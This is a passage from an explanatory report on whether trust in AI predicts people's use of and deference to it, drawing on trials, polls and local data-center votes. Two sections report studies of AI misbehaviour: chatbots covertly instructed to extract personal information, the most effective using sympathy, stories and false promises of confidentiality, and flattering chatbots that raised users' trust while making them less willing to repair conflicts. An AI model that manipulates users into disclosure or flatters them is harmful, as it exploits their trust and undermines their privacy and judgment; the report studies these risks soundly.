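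Only about half of the people with a whole-page chatbot sent it a message. If trust did not change among the others, it must have risen by about 26 points among those who messaged it (13 ÷ 0.5). Otherwise, just seeing a chatbot on a government page made some people think better of AI, perhaps because the government appeared to vouch for it.

The extra trust in AI did not come from better results. On average, people with a chatbot answered slightly fewer questions correctly than those without one. Those who used it did better than those who ignored it, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. People with a whole-page chatbot were also slightly less likely to call the information they found trustworthy (89 to 90 percent, against 92 percent without a chatbot). BIT surveyed participants minutes after the tasks and did not follow up, so the trial doesn't show whether the extra trust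 lasted or led people to use AI more.

#### Trust after longer use

Longer experience has more mixed effects. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. After they first used it, trust rose for 49 percent and fell for 17 percent. After a whole project, trust rose for 39 percent and fell for 37 percent. Programmers soon find out whether code works, so their trust can adjust to the tool's performance. The woman with the rash gets much less feedback, so her first good impression might last longer.

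People can also come to trust a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that either flattered them or did not. Participants who received flattering replies rated those replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict. If people act on that intention to return, both their trust and their use will grow without the advice getting any better. Either measure might then predict reliance well without showing whether the reliance is sensible.

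Experience also seems to change how much people delegate. In Anthropic's 2026 data on Claude Code, its agent for writing software, new users let the agent carry out all its actions without approving each one in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

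These data come closest to showing deference growing with use, but part of the growth may be selection. People who disliked the agent probably stopped long before their 750th session, leaving those who were readier to delegate. The data are also about software, not personal advice. A programmer can run tests and undo a bad change, but someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice usually can't get it back.

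#### Changing beliefs without changing use

The opposite experiment is to improve people's opinion of AI and see whether they use it more. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in a survey of 18,000 Danish workers from 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and accountants, reported in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024). They told a randomly chosen group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks, then asked workers about their use two weeks later. An earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), reports that the information changed workers' beliefs and intentions but did not detectably change their use of ChatGPT.

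Even without the experiment, workers' beliefs were a weak guide to whether they planned to use ChatGPT, and their circumstances seem to have mattered more. Among those who thought it could halve the time a task took, only about 23 percent planned to use it for that task within two weeks. The obstacles they mentioned most were employer restrictions and a need for training. In a later study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) report that employers' encouragement and training increased adoption and narrowed the differences between demographic groups.

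The British and Danish experiments suggest that contact with AI raises people's trust in it more readily than a better opinion of AI raises their use of it. The comparison is rough because the Danish workers learned that ChatGPT saves time, not that they could trust it, and two weeks may be too short for a new belief to change behaviour. At home, no employer forbids the woman to ask about her rash, so her opinion of the chatbot probably affects her use of it more than a worker's opinion does.

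Influence in both directions is also possible. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, a 14-day diary study of Chinese design students, tracked their use of AI and their confidence in their own ability to learn design. More use than usual on one day predicted slightly more confidence on the next (0.043), and more confidence predicted slightly more use (0.059). Self-confidence is different from trust in AI, but a similar design would work well for studying trust.

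### Forecasting 2026 from the polls of 2023 and 2024

Another way to compare the predictors is to ask how well the evidence available in mid-2024 would have forecast later reliance. Many people were wary of AI in health care. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2023, 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their health care provider relied on AI. In the BIT trial, 46 percent of participants thought that AI should not be used in health care at all. In KFF's June 2024 poll, only 36 percent of people who had used AI trusted chatbots on health, and the share was far lower among people who had not used AI.

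KFF's May 2026 figure for the share of American adults who used AI for health was about 59 percent. A forecast that assumed only people who trusted AI on health would use it for that purpose would have been at most 36 percent. A forecast that assumed use would stay the same would have been about 37 percent, counting everyone who did not answer "never". Both would have been more than 20 points too low.

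A third forecaster, who looked at trends, would have had to choose between two conflicting ones. Americans' concern about AI had risen sharply in 2023, which might have suggested that use would stall. But chatbot use was growing, which correctly suggested that people would ask chatbots more health questions.

These errors are in predicting total use, and a measure that gets the total wrong can still predict well which people use AI more. In KFF's March 2026 poll, adults who trusted AI on health were far more likely than others to have asked it about health. If everyone becomes more likely to use AI, whether or not they trust it, trust can still distinguish heavy users from light ones even though a forecast based on it is far too low.

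The test is weak. KFF polled different people in 2024 and 2026, so nobody knows how many of the new users had distrusted AI two years earlier. People also chose whether to start using AI, and those who did may have been the ones whose opinion of it had already improved. Chatbots also got much better in those two years, so someone who distrusted them in 2024 but uses them in 2026 may have changed their behaviour because the product changed.

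Companies also built AI into search engines and office software, so some people who told KFF they use AI for health information may not have chosen to use it.

The early questions also did not match the later behaviour. A patient can be uncomfortable with her doctor relying on AI and still ask a chatbot herself without contradiction, because she decides what to do with the chatbot's answer. The result also depends on how use is measured. KFF's lower estimate, 32 percent in March 2026, is within the first forecaster's limit of 36 percent.

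### A fair comparison of trust and past use

A better test would record trust and past use in the same people and return a year later to see who relies on AI. The following figures are invented, and only show how the comparison would work. Researchers sort 1,000 people by whether they trust a chatbot on health and whether they have asked it a health question in the past year:

| Group (invented figures) | People | Ask a health question in the next year | Share |
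|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it, have used it | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Trust it, have not used it | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Do not trust it, have used it | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Do not trust it, have not used it | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Taken alone, trust predicts later use fairly well. Of the 400 people who trust the chatbot, 70 percent ask it a question in the next year, compared with 32 percent of the 600 who don't. Past use is a better predictor, since 74 percent of past users ask again, compared with 20 percent of the others. Someone who predicts that only those who trust the chatbot will ask is right about 690 of the 1,000 people, compared with 770 for someone who predicts that only past users will.

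The researchers should then check how much each measure adds to predictions based on the other. Trust raises the share who ask from 65 to 80 percent among past users, and from 15 to 40 percent among people who have never asked. The relative increase is much larger in the second group, so trust is most informative about newcomers. But adding trust to past use improves a forecast only if the forecaster can give probabilities. It doesn't change yes-or-no predictions, because past users are above 50 percent and newcomers below it, whether or not they trust AI.

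With real data, the researchers would need to repeat the exercise for each degree of deference, because the same 1,000 people might sort quite differently if the outcome were following the chatbot's advice rather than asking for it.

### When the conditions change

Past use predicts later use well as long as the reasons for it persist. Suppose that, in the invented example, newspapers report that the chatbot has given dangerous advice to thousands of patients. The people who trust it carry on as before, but most of those who used it without trusting it leave, and only 40 of these 200 ask again instead of 130. The forecast from past use is now correct for 680 people, and the forecast from trust is correct for 780. Trust added little to the prediction in a year without such news, but it is now the better predictor because the users who lacked it were the most ready to leave.

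Real scandals are less simple, since they also lower trust among people who had it. The general evidence supports only half of the example. In Ouellette and Wood's data, attitudes predict about as well in changing settings as in stable ones, at 0.30. Past behaviour predicts much less well than before, which brings it down to about the same level, and intentions predict better than either.

A price rise could have a similar effect. If the woman asks a chatbot about her health every week because it is free, her record doesn't show whether she would pay $20 a month for it. Her opinion of the answers or her access to a doctor might. She might also stop asking the chatbot if her surgery opened in the evenings, without thinking any less of it.

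After a new law, whether attitudes or past behavior better predicts use depends on what the law does. If it forbids chatbots to answer medical questions, use will fall regardless of people's attitudes or past behavior. If it only requires chatbots to ask users whether they want medical advice from an AI, people who had been asking out of habit would have to decide, and their attitudes could matter more. The Dutch students may have been in a similar position when their universities introduced rules on AI, although trust did not clearly predict their later use either.

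Past use is also of little help in predicting whether people will do things they have not yet had a chance to do. Few patients, for example, have let a program choose their doctor or cancel an appointment. A forecaster could look at their experience with chatbots instead, but asking a question is different from handing over a decision. When an act is new to nearly everyone, asking people about it is probably the best measure available, and the laboratory studies of new attitudes suggest that their answers help predict behavior, at least for the first few weeks.

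## Does distrust limit what people let AI do or decide?

Few people have had to decide whether a program may cancel a doctor's appointment for them, so researchers mostly study such decisions by asking people what they would allow. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 online participants in the United States and Britain six tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close, choosing a charity donation and screening job candidates. For each task, participants said which of three AI advisers, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act on their behalf. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends, which they could edit before sending.

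| The adviser's role | Choices in which participants refused all three advisers | Participants who refused every time |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 12% | 7 of 121 |
| Drafting | 27% | 16 of 121 |
| Acting | 38% | 28 of 121 |

The difference between consulting and acting is 26 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 to 32. Both roles were tested on the same six tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. The drafting questions used different situations, so that row is harder to compare.

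Before choosing whether to let an adviser act, participants had filled in a questionnaire about their values and read each adviser's replies to eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. One adviser always recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite. So anyone who refused all three turned down an adviser designed to agree with them. Among participants who would let an adviser act, none of the three was clearly more popular. People seem to have cared more about keeping control than about whether the AI shared their values, though they had to choose without seeing how it would handle the new tasks.

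Participants still picked an AI to do the job in 62 percent of the choices about acting, whereas 68 percent of YouGov's respondents said they would never trust AI to act for them without reviewing each action. The samples differ, but people may also accept delegation more readily when the task and the adviser are named. All the choices were hypothetical, which could bias the result in either direction. People might delegate less if a real friend were about to receive the message, or more if it saved them an hour.

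Park and colleagues found that people are generally more reluctant to let AI act than to consult it. They asked participants how often they used AI and how much they knew about it, but not how much they trusted it, so their results don't show whether distrustful people are more reluctant than others.

### When institutions use AI to decide

Americans are much more restrictive about AI making decisions people can't ignore, such as refusing a loan, than about AI giving advice they can ignore, such as advice about a rash. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults on whether AI should decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each of these decisions, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision, and 45 to 54 percent said AI should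 play no part. Thirty-four percent would let AI assist with hiring decisions, and 26 percent with parole.

Many of these people use AI themselves. Seventy-two percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. Daily users were almost as likely as adults overall to say they were worried about AI (48 percent, compared with half of all adults).

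Fifty-nine percent of adults wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Since 72 percent had used AI, at least 31 percent (72 + 59 − 100) must have both used it and wanted it strictly regulated. Sixty-two percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

The parties agree on regulation even though their confidence in AI has moved in opposite directions. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who had confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Confidence alone doesn't settle people's views on regulation. Since 57 percent of Republicans want AI strictly regulated, at least 13 percent (56 + 57 − 100) must want this while also having confidence in AI. Rutgers used a nonrandom online sample, so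 these percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests.

Perceived risk appears to predict support for AI regulation better than distrust does. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, as did those who knew more about AI. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no significant difference.

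The team also showed respondents pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. Both measures are survey answers, so the link between them doesn't show that people who fear AI will act on that fear.

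People who fear AI may not support new rules if they think existing ones are adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether current European Union rules are appropriate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements.

### From opposition to votes

In November 2026, Americans had an unusual chance to vote against part of the AI industry. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers that run AI. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of these votes. Other counts are lower, including the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), but in those counts, too, restrictions lost only once.

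Some residents also put the measures on the ballot themselves. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centers. About 80 percent of voters overturned the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures nationwide, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

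These votes fit the correspondence principle well. In national exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the side favoring restrictions won 73 percent of the vote across the 47 measures. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the places with measures were not typical of the country. Support for restrictions also depended on how closely a measure matched what people said they opposed. It averaged 81 percent when the ballot asked whether residents wanted data centers, and 51 percent when it proposed a planning procedure without mentioning them. The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure proposed such a procedure.

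#### How much of this was about AI

Opposition to a data center is a poor measure of distrust in AI. Lundry reports that when Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, they split 40 to 40 percent. Fifty-two percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town, although a data center does the same work in any location. Some people want AI development to continue but don't want a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home.

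People's concerns about data centers are more often about electricity bills and resource use than about AI. In a poll by TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15 percent named harms from AI. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, while a minority mentioned AI itself. Opposition to a local data center was also more common among people who worried about the environment (78 percent) than among those who did not (52 percent).

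Distrust of the AI industry probably added to the opposition to data centers. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 6,872 registered voters in which 67 percent cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers, and 59 percent cited a belief that corporations would get most of the gains from AI. Someone who believes this may still expect a chatbot's answers to be right.

#### Votes for candidates

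The effect on elections for Congress is less clear. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3 percent named data centers.

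Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed to their defeat. That is plausible, but Democrats were already more opposed to data centers, so opponents could have been more likely to vote Democratic even if the issue changed nobody's vote.

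### Using AI every day and voting to restrict it

A resident of Wilmington could vote against the data center and still ask a chatbot about a rash without contradicting herself. The chatbot would work just as well from a data center in another state, so her vote would have almost no effect on her as a user.

She could also consistently vote for a rule that did limit her own use. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which a chatbot is worth $10 a month to each person, but each person's use adds $15 a month to an electricity bill that everyone shares equally. The figures are invented, and the results for one resident are:

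| What happens | Her benefit | Her share of the cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the chatbot | $10 | $15 | −$5 |
| She alone stops | $0 | $14.985 | −$14.985 |
| A rule stops everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

While her neighbours use the chatbot, she is better off using it too, because stopping alone would save her a cent and a half and cost her $10. But she would be even better off if nobody used it, so she has good reason to vote for the rule. The same reasoning applies to harms that are harder to price, such as lost jobs or forged videos, because one person who stops using AI barely reduces them.

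Other voters want rules because they use AI. A woman who asks a chatbot about her health has more reason than most to want someone to test its medical advice. She would be inconsistent only if her vote and her use rested on conflicting judgments of the same thing. For example, she might vote to ban medical chatbots because she thinks nobody should act on their advice, and then act on it herself.

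### An adviser that works against its user

Rules can restrict a harmful system even if its users don't notice the harm, but a person's distrust protects her only if it makes her cautious with the chatbot she is using. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many participants who never saw the correct answers failed to recognise an adviser that was always wrong. A trial at King's College London tested a different danger, a chatbot whose designer wants the user's personal information.

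Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three language models with four sets of instructions. Participants could discuss anything they liked and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards. The instructions were:

- **Benign.** The chatbot simply converses.
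- **Direct.** It asks for personal information in every reply.
- **User benefit.** It first does what the user wants, then asks for personal information.
- **Reciprocal.** It also offers sympathy, tells stories about other people's experiences and promises confidentiality.

All three malicious versions obtained significantly more personal information than the benign one. More than 90 percent of the people who talked to them disclosed some. When the team asked for personal data on a form before the chat, offering a more personalised experience in return, only 24 percent gave any. People seem to be much less guarded in a conversation than on a form.

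Some versions fooled people more than others. People felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated them a greater risk to privacy. They also trusted both less than the benign chatbot and were more likely to say they had given them false information. The team could check some of these claims against the recruitment company's records. Of the 40 people whose false answers it confirmed, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. Distrust did protect people here, but they distrusted the particular chatbot they were using, because of behaviour they could see.

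Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report giving it false information, yet it collected more personal information from them. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective. The other two malicious versions collected significantly more information, but users of the reciprocal one seemed less aware of the risk, and the information they gave was more often true.

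The trial compared chatbots rather than people with different levels of trust, so it can't show whether someone wary of AI in general would have told the reciprocal chatbot less. All the participants had used chatbots before, and some may have relaxed because they were in a research study. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, which might reflect caution or what the chatbots asked for.

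Experience may not help people spot such a chatbot. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 percent right and all adults got 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A regulator could inspect a chatbot's instructions, which its users never see. The King's College team recommends early audits and stricter rules against covert data collection. If people who distrust AI vote for such rules, their distrust could protect them from a chatbot they would have trusted in conversation.

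### Attachment to one model

Users can also organise to keep an AI system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying users. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the protests continued after OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February. Users described the model as a companion, a source of emotional support and a substitute therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless".

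After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, compared the model to a friend and reported crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27 percent). Other users had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o and complained of losing a tool their business depended on. Their complaints don't show that they deferred to the model's judgment.

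The protesters also tried to influence OpenAI's decisions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 6,262 posts, about 11 percent of the classifiable ones, were about collective action to save the model. Another roughly 8,800, about 15 percent, were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. At least some people were therefore loyal to a model while questioning its maker, which is a reason to doubt that distrust of AI companies keeps people from relying on a product they know.

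This evidence is suggestive at best. The posts come from people who cared enough to write them, and the team classified only about 57,000, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The posts also don't show what the protesters thought of AI in general. If most of them had always liked it, we can't infer from their attachment whether distrust would have restrained them.

Even so, general distrust of AI would probably do little to limit how much people defer to a system they know well. If someone has used the same assistant for a year, the correspondence principle implies that her opinion of it should be a better predictor of what she lets it do than her opinion of AI in general. People's trust in the reciprocal chatbot suggests that an assistant's manner may shape that opinion more than its reliability does. Users of Claude Code also seemed to delegate more to it as they gained experience.

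General distrust should matter more before that familiarity develops, when a person decides whether to give a new system access to her accounts. It should also matter when an institution chooses the system for her and she can judge it only by her opinion of AI in general. The woman with the rash might oppose software that decides which patients see a doctor, but still let her own AI assistant cancel her appointment.
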